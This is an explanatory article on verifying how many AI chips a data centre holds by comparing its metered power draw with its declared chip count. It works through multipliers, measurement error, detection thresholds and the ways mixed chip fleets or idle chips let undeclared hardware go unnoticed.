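# Detecting undeclared AI chips by comparing a data centre's power draw with its declared chip count

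## What the check compares, and why a verifier would want it

Power accounting is a way to check how many AI chips a data centre holds by comparing the electricity the site uses with the electricity its declared chips should use. Suppose the data centre's operator declares 100,000 H100s, which are Nvidia chips for training and running AI models. The verifier, the party that must check this declaration, has only the declaration and an electricity meter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). If the meter shows much more than such a site should need, the surplus may be powering undeclared chips. If the reading fits the declaration, it limits how many undeclared chips the site could be running. How tight that limit is depends on how accurately the verifier can predict the draw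 and on what else runs off the same meter.

### From the chip to the site

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as the H100 or Google's TPU. Scher and Thiergart take their working definition from US export controls, which are based on a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether its maker markets it for data centres. Most ordinary processors (CPUs) and most graphics chips not intended for data centres don't meet that definition. A site can therefore hold a good deal of computing equipment that uses electricity but would not appear in an AI chip declaration.

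AI chips are installed in servers, such as Nvidia's own DGX H100, which holds eight H100s along with CPUs, memory, network cards and fans. Operators stack servers in racks, which are cabinets whose contents share a power feed and network switches. A data centre is the building, or part of a building, that houses the racks. At this density, 100,000 H100s fill 12,500 servers, or 3,125 racks if each rack holds four servers.

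Four terms describe the power that all this uses. *Rated power*, also called thermal design power or TDP, is the maximum sustained power draw that a chip's maker specifies. It is 700 watts for the version of the H100 in that server. The 130 MW figure works out at 1,300 watts per chip, nearly twice as much, because Scher and Thiergart start from Nvidia's data sheet for the whole server, which also has other parts that need power.

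*IT load* is the power that servers, storage and network equipment use, excluding cooling and electrical losses. *Power usage effectiveness*, or PUE, is the facility's total power divided by its IT load. A site with an IT load of 130 MW and a PUE of 1.2 draws 156 MW. The extra 26 MW goes to overheads such as cooling and transformer losses, but would be enough to run another 20,000 H100s at 1,300 watts each. A verifier who reads the meter at the site boundary therefore needs an accurate PUE.

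*Utilisation* is a chip's rate of computation as a share of its maximum. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the workload (the job the chip is running), the hardware and the programming. Power draw is not simply proportional to utilisation, because a chip also uses power to move data to and from memory and other devices, and loses some to leakage whatever it is doing. The declared chips' rated power sets only an upper limit on their draw, so an operator whose declared chips are half idle could run some undeclared chips without exceeding that limit.

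### Where a meter can sit

Grid power enters a site at one or a few connection points, divides among the halls, passes through distribution units that feed the racks, and reaches the servers. A verifier can measure it at any of these places. Sub-metering means putting separate meters on halls, rows, racks or servers instead of using one for the whole site.

| Position of the meter | What the reading covers | Meters needed for 100,000 H100s |
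|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Everything that runs on grid power: AI chips, other computers, cooling, lighting, electrical losses | One or a few |
| Hall | The equipment in one room, with or without its cooling, depending on the wiring | A handful |
| Rack distribution unit | The servers and switches in one rack | About 3,000 |
| Server | Eight AI chips with their CPUs, memory and fans | 12,500 |
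| Single chip | The chip alone | 100,000 |

A verifier would not start with the finest metering, because it needs the most new hardware, as the table's last column shows. Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data centre, whereas precise readings from single chips may require a redesigned server with an extra part between each chip and its power supply. The advantage of finer metering is that the verifier has less to subtract. Every CPU, network chip and cooling pump that shares a meter with the AI chips uses power that the verifier has to estimate, and each estimate adds error. Baker and colleagues mention one sensor per rack as a compromise for a verifier who can accept a larger margin of error.

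A verifier with rack meters still benefits from a meter at the grid connection, because each rack meter measures only the power its own rack draws. If the operator runs a cable around the rack meters to an undeclared row, every rack reading will match the declaration, and only the grid meter will show the surplus. An on-site generator would bypass the grid meter too. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and compare the meter readings with the site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat emissions.

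### Who would want the check

States that agree to limit AI development would want to know whether the others are keeping to the limit. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on how far the parties can verify them. Chips are the obvious thing to count, because training the most capable models takes thousands of them and only a handful of companies design and make them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's work there, puts tracking the location of chips first among its three illustrative goals. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would gather chips into monitored facilities and send inspectors to look for chips held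 elsewhere. Governments would either buy the chips or let owners keep control of those housed in the facilities.

The check is especially well suited to enforcing a "compute cap", a limit on the total computing power that a party may own, because an undeclared chip counts towards the limit whatever it is doing. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier of such a cap does not need to know how the chips are used. An operator with secrets to protect should find the check easier to accept than most alternatives, since a meter reading of total electricity use reveals very little about its models or data.

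Export-control authorities are the other likely users of the check. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the rules. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the diversion of chips to China and other unauthorised countries "indisputable" and its exact volume unknown. In the same month C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, described routes that were still active, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia.

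In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview for CSET, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. CSET did not produce that figure and does not name its source, but the figure is close to the median estimate of 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has a 90 per cent interval from 211,000 to 1,086,000. Many of the chips were newer and faster than the H100, so Epoch AI's median is equivalent in computing power to about 660,000 H100s.

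Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. On the export side, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, about 157,000 chips, reduced the total to account for allegations that may be false or overstated, and then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by the volume each might sell. Both methods rely on guesses, especially about the share of diversion that is discovered, which Epoch AI puts at 10 to 80 per cent. The median is therefore uncertain, and the range is a better guide. Even the lower end of the range would fill two sites of the size in the opening example.

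The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to the reporting that Epoch AI uses, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only some 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled. Site visits do not always settle such doubts. In written testimony to the US House science committee, Gregory Allen quotes a press investigation which found that smugglers with notice of an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other servers.

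If a company has passed on a third of its chips, its meter would show less power use than its paperwork implies. That is weak evidence of diversion, because idle chips also lower the reading. The surplus would appear at the data centre that received the chips, and if that is in China, BIS has no meter there. CSET compared five kinds of location check (physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory tools and geolocation), and power metering was not among them. The smuggling estimates matter more to the check's other user, the verifier of an agreement to limit chips. By those estimates, hundreds of thousands of chips may be running without appearing in any exporter's records, and a state that signed such an agreement could leave them out of its declarations with little fear that sales records would contradict it.

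### Where the idea comes from

The name "power accounting" comes from a report Scher and Thiergart published in November 2024. It has a short entry in a 37-row appendix table of possible building blocks for locating AI chips, grouped with other measures for inspecting data centres, such as counting the chips and auditing the site's security. The verifier compares the power draw expected from the type and number of chips with the actual draw, to "build confidence that there are not undeclared chips". According to the entry, the comparison is difficult where a site mixes older, less efficient chips with newer ones, or AI chips with other kinds.

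"Build confidence" is a modest aim, and the rest of the report explains why. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a state willing to spend billions of dollars to evade the rules, so they want measures that make a violation many times harder, for instance by making a banned training run take more than a hundred times as long. They think weaker measures can still be useful in combination, and power accounting looks like one of these. MIRI's later summary mentions power draw only as a way to tell what kind of work chips are doing, not as a way to count them.

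Three months earlier, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) had proposed a similar method, "energy monitoring", in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. The verifier would measure the energy that reaches a data centre, or obtain the grid data by espionage, and use it to estimate how much computing the site can do. Wasil and colleagues expected such coarse readings to catch only large violations, and noted that a state could mask a site's energy use or place the data centre inside a power plant. Power accounting is a simpler task because the verifier already has a declaration and only has to judge whether the listed equipment explains the reading.

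Baker and colleagues compare the resources that large AI projects consume and prefer to track chips rather than electricity, because electricity has so many other uses that tracking it would mean looking into a great deal of unrelated activity. This objection is strongest for a whole country's grid. Most of those other uses are absent from a declared AI data centre, although the ones that remain (cooling, storage and ordinary servers) are what make it hard to compare power draw with the chip count.

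### Three ways to hide computing

The operator in the opening example could cheat in several ways. It could install 110,000 chips in the declared building and report 100,000. It could report all its chips but use 20,000 of them for a training run that it describes as weather simulation. Or it could keep 10,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse. Baker and colleagues classify these as undeclared clusters within known data centres, undeclared uses of declared clusters, and standalone hidden clusters, and a verifier needs different tools for each.

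Power accounting is meant to detect undeclared chips at a known site. It would miss a secret training run on declared chips, because the chip count would still match the declaration. To detect such a run, Baker and colleagues would use power readings from sensors placed close to the chips to estimate the total amount of computing, then check whether the declared jobs account for it. Power accounting would also miss chips in a hidden warehouse with its own power supply. For hidden sites, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for buildings. They list power grid analysis as an aid, but caution that some naval reactors produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a determined state might generate a large site's power covertly.

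A rational cheat will pick the route least likely to be discovered, and Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. A good meter check would push undeclared chips out of known data centres and into hidden ones, which cost more to build and involve more people who might talk. The check is worth having, provided that someone is also looking for hidden data centres.

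The cheat may also spread the chips across several sites. Scher and Thiergart worry about groups as small as 5,000 chips because of advances in distributed training, which lets separate data centres work on a single model. At the example site, 5,000 extra H100s running at full power would add 6.5 MW to the IT load, or nearly 8 MW at the grid connection once cooling and losses are included. That is 5 per cent of the expected 156 MW.

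## Calculating the expected draw and the smallest surplus a meter can reveal

Whether a verifier would notice a 5 per cent surplus depends on how accurately they can estimate the site's draw without undeclared chips. The estimate is a short multiplication, but each number in it may be wrong by a few per cent, and a few per cent of a large site's draw is enough to power thousands of chips. The worked examples below use imaginary sites and assumed error rates to illustrate the arithmetic.

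### The formula and its multipliers

A verifier could start from the formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page that documents the research group's dataset of large AI computing clusters:

> Peak power = rated power per chip × number of chips × server overhead × PUE

The declaration gives the number and type of chips, and the maker's data sheet gives each chip's rated power. But Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists this as "up to 700W (configurable)", so an operator may have set a lower limit.

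Server overhead is the factor that converts the chips' power into the power of the servers that hold them. Epoch AI uses 1.82, based on the specifications of the DGX H100 server. Nvidia's guide to the server gives a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts (kW), and its eight H100s are rated at 5.6 kW in total, so the ratio is 1.82. The remaining 4.6 kW is an allowance for the server's other parts and for losses in its power supplies.

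A mistake in this multiplier can hide many chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025), the paper behind the dataset, used 2.03 and cited the same server specifications. The servers for 100,000 H100s would draw 142 MW at 2.03, compared with 127.5 MW at 1.82. A verifier using the higher figure would therefore mistake the draw of about 11,500 extra H100s for part of the expected draw.

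Multiplying by PUE then accounts for cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI takes its value from a US government-funded survey of data centre energy use, in which specialised AI facilities averaged 1.14 in 2023, against 1.43 for all data centres. For other years, Pilz and colleagues subtract the same gap of 0.29 from the general average, which gives a decline from 1.31 in 2016 to 1.10 in 2025. These averages are good enough for a dataset of several hundred systems, but a verifier has to know the PUE of one site, which may be well above or below the average.

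For newer equipment, Epoch AI uses a single multiplier of 2.5, based on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized server with 72 chips. This multiplier covers the facility's total power, whereas the 1.82 multiplier covers only the server's, so the two are not directly comparable. A separate Epoch AI analysis allows a comparison by breaking the GB200 figure into its parts. The chip's own rating of 1,200 watts comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm.

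| | H100 site in the example below | GB200 site |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power of one chip | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| Server overhead | 1.82 | 1.53 |
| Switches and other equipment between servers | Left out | 1.14 |
| PUE | 1.2 (assumed) | 1.4 (at peak load) |
| All multipliers together | 2.19 | 2.44 |
| Power per chip at the grid connection | 1.53 kW | 2.93 kW |

In the GB200 system, a smaller share of the server's power goes to parts other than the AI chips, so the H100's overhead would be wrong for it. The 1.82 for the H100 comes from the rating of one server, so it leaves out the switches that connect servers. If those added 14 per cent, as in the GB200 design, the IT load for 100,000 H100s would be 145 MW instead of 127.5 MW.

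The PUE of 1.4 is higher than the 1.14 because it is Epoch AI's "peak" PUE, the ratio when the site is working at its maximum. It averages two estimates, 1.44 and 1.35. The usual PUE compares average facility power with average IT power. For an IT load of 127.5 MW, the expected total is 145 MW at a PUE of 1.14 and 179 MW at 1.4. A verifier therefore has to match the PUE to the reading, using an annual average for a year's electricity use and something closer to the peak figure for a busy hour.

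Rounding the multiplier from 2.44 to 2.5 also matters at a site with 100,000 GB200 chips, where the difference is 7 MW, enough for about 2,400 more of them. The difference is harmless in Epoch AI's own calculation, which used the multiplier to estimate that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts.

### From peak power to expected draw

The formula gives the power a site would need with every chip at full load. Epoch AI and Pilz and colleagues both warn that actual consumption is different. Pilz and colleagues add that a system's average draw is usually only a fraction of its peak. For supercomputers with both figures available, they found that the peak was on average 1.5 times the draw during a standard benchmark.

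To predict the meter reading, the verifier also needs the *load level*, which is the average power drawn by a chip and its share of the server, divided by their maximum draw. Because load level measures power rather than computation, it can be high even when utilisation is low.

A site with several types of chip needs a separate line for each type:

> Expected draw = PUE × the sum, over all chip types, of (number × rated power × server overhead × load level)

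Pilz and colleagues also add up different chip types, but they apply one server overhead to all of them and list this as a limitation. Suppose a site declares 60,000 H100s at a load level of 80 per cent and 20,000 GB200 chips at 60 per cent. The H100 servers should draw 61 MW and the GB200 servers 22 MW. With a PUE of 1.2, and again leaving out the equipment between servers, the site should draw about 100 MW. The verifier has to supply a server overhead and a load level for each chip type, and an error in any of them changes the result.

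### How large a surplus has to be

The calculation is easiest for a site with only one type of chip, running at full load. If each eight-chip server draws 10.2 kW, each of the 100,000 H100s accounts for 1.275 kW, and the IT load is 127.5 MW. (Scher and Thiergart give the rounder figure of 130 MW.) With a PUE of 1.2, the expected draw at the grid connection is 153 MW, or 1.53 kW per chip.

Suppose the verifier's estimate has a standard error of 5 per cent, or 7.65 MW. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of estimates fall within 7.65 MW of the true value. So even if the site has no undeclared chips, the metered draw will often be several megawatts above or below the estimate.

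The verifier has to choose how large a surplus should raise the alarm. Only high readings count, because undeclared chips can't reduce the draw. If the verifier accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at an honest site, the threshold on a bell curve is 1.645 standard errors, or 12.6 MW, above the expected draw, so any reading over 165.6 MW raises the alarm.

An operator whose undeclared chips draw exactly 12.6 MW has an even chance of escaping, since the error is as likely to push the surplus below the threshold as above it. To catch a cheat 95 per cent of the time, the verifier needs the extra draw to be another 1.645 standard errors higher. This gives the smallest detectable surplus:

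> (1.645 + 1.645) × 7.65 MW = 3.29 × 7.65 MW ≈ 25 MW

That is about 16,500 H100s at 1.53 kW each. With a standard error of 1 per cent, the smallest detectable surplus falls to 5 MW, or about 3,300 chips. The verifier would need a standard error of about 1.5 per cent at this site to detect the 5,000 chips that worry Scher and Thiergart.

The verifier chooses both rates, and stricter rates raise the smallest surplus it can detect. For our example site, with its 5 per cent standard error, lowering the chance of a false alarm to 1 per cent would raise the multiplier from 3.29 to 3.97 and the smallest detectable surplus to about 19,900 chips. That may still be worthwhile for a verifier with many sites to check, because at a 5 per cent rate, monthly checks on 100 honest sites would produce about five false alarms a month.

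For the detection rate, Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a standard result from the theory of inspections. A rational operator cheats only if

> chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the penalty is as large as the gain, a 50 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating, and the verifier of the example site can deter anyone who would hide 8,200 chips or more. If the operator values the gain at nine times the penalty, the chance has to be 90 per cent, and the verifier can deter only those who would hide about 14,600 chips or more. Parshall calls the detection goal "largely a political decision", because it depends on how a potential cheat sees the risks and rewards. A state that thinks a secret model would bring a decisive advantage is hard to deter with any realistic detection rate.

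The same percentage error also hides more chips at a larger site:

| Declared H100s | Expected draw | Smallest detectable number, 5% error | Smallest detectable number, 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15.3 MW | 1,650 | 330 |
| 100,000 | 153 MW | 16,500 | 3,300 |
| 200,000 | 306 MW | 33,000 | 6,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,530 MW | 165,000 | 33,000 |

Small differences in power draw between individual H100s largely cancel out in a group of 100,000. But an error in the assumed overhead or PUE applies to every chip, so the resulting error in megawatts grows in proportion to the size of the site.

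This is a problem for the method's future because AI sites have been growing quickly. The largest system that Pilz and colleagues recorded, xAI's Colossus in March 2025, had 200,000 chips. They projected that the leading system would have two million by 2030 if trends continued. At a site that size, even with a 1 per cent error, a verifier could miss more than 60,000 chips, which is more than enough for a large secret cluster.

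### What averaging can and cannot remove

Watching the meter for longer greatly reduces random error, meaning error that differs from one reading to the next and is as likely to be high as low. Averaging independent readings divides the random error by the square root of the number of readings. If each hourly reading has a random error of 2 per cent, the average over 30 days, or 720 readings, has an error of less than 0.1 per cent. The improvement would be smaller in practice because real readings are not fully independent, since a busy hour tends to follow another busy hour, but random error is still a minor problem for a verifier who can wait.

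Averaging more readings does not reduce systematic error, because the error is the same in every reading. Suppose the verifier uses a PUE of 1.2 for the example site when the true value is 1.15. With only the declared chips, the site would draw 146.6 MW, 6.4 MW less than expected. The operator could add about 4,300 undeclared chips, and the meter would show the 153 MW the verifier expected. A year of readings would give the same result as a day, and would make the verifier more confident in the wrong conclusion.

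If the true PUE is 1.25, the mistake harms an honest operator, whose site will show a surplus of 6.4 MW every month. When errors are systematic like this, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate means that the same honest sites are flagged repeatedly. A second reading, which would usually clear the operator if the errors were purely random, would instead seem to confirm the accusation.

Most of the error in power accounting is probably systematic, and little of it comes from the meter. Parshall lists 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 per cent as common accuracy classes for electricity meters. At 153 MW, even a 0.5 per cent error is less than 0.8 MW, or 500 chips. A better meter would help little, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, if the error is 4 per cent in the servers' draw and 3 per cent in the PUE, the two together make 5 per cent, and a meter error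 of 0.5 per cent raises the total only to 5.02 per cent.

The verifier would gain more by reducing the larger errors. Metering the IT load removes the PUE from the calculation, but in this illustration the 4 per cent error in the servers' draw remains. To reach a total error of 1 per cent without such a meter, the verifier would have to know both the servers' draw and the PUE to within about 0.7 per cent. Data sheets and industry averages are far less accurate than that, so the verifier would need measurements from the site itself and would have to ensure that the operator had not influenced them. Cooling alone could make the estimate inaccurate, since Epoch AI notes that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two.

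Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, reached a similar conclusion about a related problem, hidden computation on a chip that the verifier already knows about. They assumed a perfect meter, because random noise averages out the longer the verifier watches. Power still set only a weak limit on the hidden computation, because the verifier did not know how much energy each declared operation had used or how much the chip had used for everything else, and the operator could influence both. The same reasoning applies to a whole site, but the numbers don't, because they were measured on single A100s, the chip generation before the H100. An operator with undeclared chips also has an advantage, because hidden work on a declared chip has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, while hidden work on an undeclared chip can use all of that chip's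 time.

### Two ways to run the check

So far the declared chips have run at full load. Real chips often don't, and a verifier can deal with this in two ways.

The simpler way is a *ceiling test*. The verifier calculates the most power the declared chips could draw, 153 MW in the example, and raises the alarm only if the meter reading exceeds that by more than an allowance for error. The verifier doesn't need to know what the chips are doing, and an honest operator can run any job at any time without setting off the alarm. If the ceiling is right, a reading above it is strong evidence of undeclared equipment.

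But the ceiling leaves room for many undeclared chips. If the declared chips run at 70 per cent of their maximum draw, they use 107 MW, which is 46 MW below the ceiling. That is enough to run about 30,000 undeclared H100s at full power, or about 43,000 at 70 per cent. This gap exists even if the verifier has the rated power, the overhead and the PUE exactly right, so it adds to the errors already described.

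A busy site could also hide many extra chips. Parshall cites measurements in which the heaviest jobs on an H100 server average at most 76 per cent of its rated power. At that level, 24,000 extra chips could run at full power without pushing the site over the ceiling. The verifier could lower the ceiling to 76 per cent of the rating, but an honest site with an unusually demanding job might then exceed it.

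The operator can also deliberately make room for undeclared chips by lowering the H100's configurable power limit. If each declared chip were capped at 500 watts instead of 700, and the rest of the server drew as much as before, the site's maximum draw would fall from 153 MW to 129 MW. The 24 MW saved would run about 15,700 uncapped chips. The cap would reduce each declared chip's speed by a smaller proportion than its power, because a chip's power rises more steeply than its speed as the clock rate goes up. A verifier who could check the power limits would lower the ceiling to match, but the operator controls the software that sets them.

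The alternative is a *prediction test*, in which the verifier estimates how much power the declared chips are actually drawing and compares that with the meter reading. If the verifier knows the chips are running at 70 per cent, the expected draw is 107 MW, and the 30,000 extra chips appear as a surplus of 46 MW.

The hard part is finding the load level. The verifier can't calculate it from the site meter's reading, because the meter gives one number and there are two unknowns, the load level and the number of chips. A reading of 107 MW fits 100,000 chips at a load level of 70 per cent and 140,000 chips at 50 per cent equally well. If the verifier assumes there are 100,000 chips and calculates the load level from the reading, the answer will be 70 per cent whether or not the other 40,000 are there.

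Sensors closer to the chips are of limited help. Baker and colleagues know of no easy way to work out how fast a chip is computing, even from measurements of its power and other physical signals. The energy for each operation depends on the number format, clock speed, temperature and other factors. Some training programs also repeat calculations because fetching a stored result would take longer, so the chip performs more operations than the declared job requires.

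The verifier could instead assume that the operator runs its chips as hard as power and cooling allow, since idle chips waste money. Baker and colleagues consider a version of this assumption and note that an operator may legitimately give up some throughput to answer users faster. They also suggest running the declared job on similar hardware that the verifier trusts and measuring its power use. That could give a good prediction, but the operator would have to declare its jobs as well as its chips, and let the verifier run samples of those jobs. Much of the appeal of power accounting was that it didn't need such access.

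A prediction test needs an accurate estimate of the load. If the verifier of the example site thinks the load level is 75 per cent and it is really 70, the predicted draw is 7.65 MW too high, enough to run 5,000 undeclared H100s at full power. A poor estimate can therefore lead the verifier to miss undeclared chips, or to accuse an operator whose declared chips were simply busier than expected. The ceiling test is safer for a verifier who would have to defend an accusation in public, and a prediction test is better suited to deciding which sites deserve a closer look.

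### What the surplus does not show

If the alarm goes off, the verifier knows that the site is drawing more power than expected, but not which equipment is drawing it. A surplus of 25 MW could come from 16,500 H100s or 8,600 GB200 chips. It could also come from ordinary CPU servers or storage, which the operator never had to declare, from cooling equipment working harder in a heatwave, or from a faulty chiller. The verifier would have to rule out the other causes before treating the surplus as proof of undeclared chips, and can't do that with the site meter.

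The absence of a surplus proves even less, because a chip that is switched off draws no power. An operator could keep 20,000 undeclared H100s unplugged in a storeroom without affecting the reading. Leaving them switched on but idle would add only a little. Kimpson and colleagues measured between 63 and 96 watts for an idle A100, depending on what it had just been doing. At that rate, 10,000 idle chips would draw between 0.6 and 1 MW, not counting the rest of their servers. The smallest detectable surplus at the example site was 5 MW, even with a 1 per cent error.

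How much it matters that a meter can't detect switched-off chips depends on the agreement. If it limits the computation a party may carry out, these chips add nothing to the total until someone turns them on, and a continuously running meter may then reveal them. If it limits the chips a party may own, undeclared chips count against the limit even while unplugged. Scher and Thiergart suggest using cameras or physical inspections to confirm that chips are unplugged, but they are discussing an operator that wants to prove it has shut down its declared chips. Power readings can support a claim that chips are off, but someone has to go in and count them to find out whether the building holds more.

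## Why mixed chips and mixed loads defeat the comparison

Most of the examples so far used a site full of H100s, but real sites are more varied. Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre in Memphis, held roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s alongside about 30,000 newer GB200s, according to OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2*. Other data centres combine AI chips with web servers, storage and machines that belong to several companies. Scher and Thiergart name two difficulties, mixed chip generations and mixed uses. Both arise because the verifier of a mixed site has several unknowns but only one measurement, the site's power draw.

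### One equation, six unknowns

With two types of AI chip and a term for other equipment, the earlier formula for a mixed fleet becomes:

> Metered draw = PUE × (N₁ × P₁ × L₁ + N₂ × P₂ × L₂ + other IT load)

N₁ is the number of chips of one type, P₁ is the power one of them draws at full load, including its share of the server's power, and L₁ is their load level. N₂, P₂ and L₂ are the same quantities for the other type. The verifier can look up P₁ and P₂ in data sheets, which leaves six unknowns: the two chip counts, the two load levels, the power drawn by other IT equipment, and the PUE.

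The declaration gives a count for each of the two chip types, but those counts are what is being checked, and the power reading can only show whether the total draw matches. For example, including each chip's share of the server's power, one Nvidia B200 draws about as much as 2.2 of the older A100s. A site with 1,000 more B200s and 2,200 fewer A100s than it declared would therefore give about the same reading as if its declaration were accurate.

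Taking more readings doesn't solve this. Each hourly reading gives the verifier another equation, but it also adds three unknowns, which are the two load levels and the power drawn by other equipment. Because the chip counts stay the same, a long series of readings could reveal them if the verifier knew these other values, but a site meter can't provide those.

### Old and new chips

Excluding the power used by servers and cooling, 10 MW can run 25,000 A100 chips, each rated at 400 watts in the version that Nvidia builds into its own servers. Nvidia's data sheet lists the chip's speed as 312 trillion calculations a second in a 16-bit number format common in AI training. Together the 25,000 chips reach 7.8 exaFLOP/s, or 7.8 billion billion calculations a second.

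The B200 is two generations newer and has a rated power of up to 1,000 watts, so the same 10 MW runs 10,000 of them. Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* lists 36 petaFLOP/s (thousandths of an exaFLOP/s) for a board of eight, or 4.5 per chip. Unlike the A100 figure, this one includes the speedup from sparsity, a technique that doubles the rate by skipping multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, each B200 reaches 2.25 petaFLOP/s, the value Lockwood also lists in technical notes on the chip. The 10,000 B200s then reach 22.5 exaFLOP/s, nearly three times as much as the A100s. A verifier who overlooked the sparsity assumption would calculate a ratio of almost six.

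Including the servers widens the gap slightly. An eight-chip A100 server draws at most 6.5 kW, according to Nvidia's data sheet, and a B200 server draws about 14.3 kW, according to Nvidia's product page. So 10 MW of IT load supports about 12,300 A100s or 5,600 B200s, and the B200s together do 3.3 times as much computing.

The server overhead also differs, at 2.03 for the A100 server, 1.82 for the H100 and 1.79 for the B200. A verifier who applied the H100's value to 50,000 A100s would underestimate their power draw by about 4 MW, and an honest operator would have to explain the difference.

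The next table shows what could make up a surplus of 1 MW at the grid connection. For the first three chips, it assumes full load and a PUE of 1.2, and leaves out the switches between servers. For Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 chip, it uses Nvidia's figure of 40,000 chips in a 100 MW site.

| Chip | Power per chip at the grid connection | Chips in a 1 MW surplus | Their 16-bit computing | Their 8-bit computing |
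|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.98 kW | 1,030 | 0.32 exaFLOP/s | 0.64 exaFLOP/s |
| H100 | 1.53 kW | 650 | 0.64 exaFLOP/s | 1.3 exaFLOP/s |
| B200 | 2.15 kW | 470 | 1.05 exaFLOP/s | 2.1 exaFLOP/s |
| Rubin | 2.5 kW | 400 | 1.6 exaFLOP/s | 7.0 exaFLOP/s |

If the agreement limits the number of chips, the worst case for the verifier is a surplus of old chips, because each megawatt can run more of them. If it limits computing power, the worst case is a surplus of the newest chips the operator could have obtained. In the earlier example, the smallest detectable surplus was 25 MW, enough to run 16,500 H100s. The same power could run 10,000 Rubin chips, which have as much 8-bit computing power as about 88,000 H100s. They would nearly double the computing power of a site that had declared 100,000 H100s.

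This range widens as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the computing a leading chip does per watt doubles about every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, with entries up to September 2026, still puts the improvement at roughly 40 per cent a year. Pilz and colleagues measured 34 per cent a year for whole AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025, almost entirely because operators installed newer chips. Scher and Thiergart use a faster rate, about 60 per cent. At these rates, the newest chips would do from 4.3 to more than 10 times as much computing per watt as chips five years older.

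Rubin is about four years newer than the H100, so a trend of 40 per cent a year predicts 3.8 times as much computing per watt. The table gives 2.5 times in 16-bit format and 5.4 times in 8-bit format. The trend holds on average, but a verifier converting megawatts into computing has to know the number format as well as the chip.

Old chips that are only lightly used can also leave enough unused power to hide undeclared chips. Take a site that declares 50,000 A100s and 50,000 B200s. At full load, the A100 servers would draw 41 MW and the B200 servers 89 MW, for an IT load of 130 MW. The owner would sensibly give work to the B200s first, because they do more computing with the same electricity. If the A100s then average half their maximum draw, the site uses 20 MW less than the verifier's total, enough to run about 11,400 more B200s. Those extra B200s would do 26 exaFLOP/s of 16-bit computing,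 more than the 16 exaFLOP/s that all 50,000 A100s would do at full speed.

A low reading of this kind would not look odd. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres draw an average of 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

A declared chip count can be ambiguous. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for studying data centres says that industry sources who report a number of GB200s usually mean the processors. For Colossus 1, 200,000 H100s would draw 255 MW with their servers and 30,000 GB200 processors another 55 MW, for a total of 310 MW, which is close to the 300 MW that OODA Loop reports. If the 30,000 were superchips, the total would be 365 MW. An agreement would have to define the unit, or the verifier could find a 55 MW discrepancy that comes only from how the chips were counted.

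The label "TPU" is also too vague. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs rose by about 65 per cent from the second to the third quarter of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled. The average TPU shipped in the third quarter was therefore about a fifth more powerful than the average one shipped in the second.

### A site whose chips changed on paper

Epoch AI's recent revision of an estimate shows how little can be inferred about a mixed fleet from its power. Its analysts estimate a data centre's IT power capacity from outside, often from the cooling equipment in satellite images, and then run the peak-power formula backwards to get the number of chips. This calculation requires a chip type. When the analysts lack direct information about the type, they infer it from which chips the owner had at the time.

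Epoch AI had estimated that Huawei's data centre at Wuhu, in China, held 100,700 Ascend 910Cs, a Huawei AI chip. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* replaced that estimate with a mixture: 22,800 Ascend 910Cs, 33,300 Ascend 910Bs, 33,100 Ascend 950PRs and 83,600 H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The estimated IT power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but the estimated number of chips rose by 72 per cent, to 172,800. The site's estimated computing power fell by 45 per cent, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match the site's 8-bit speed).

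Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A meter would be far more accurate, but the analysts could not have used even a perfect one to tell which version of Wuhu was right, because the two versions differ by only 2 MW. They had assumed the wrong mix without anyone deceiving them.

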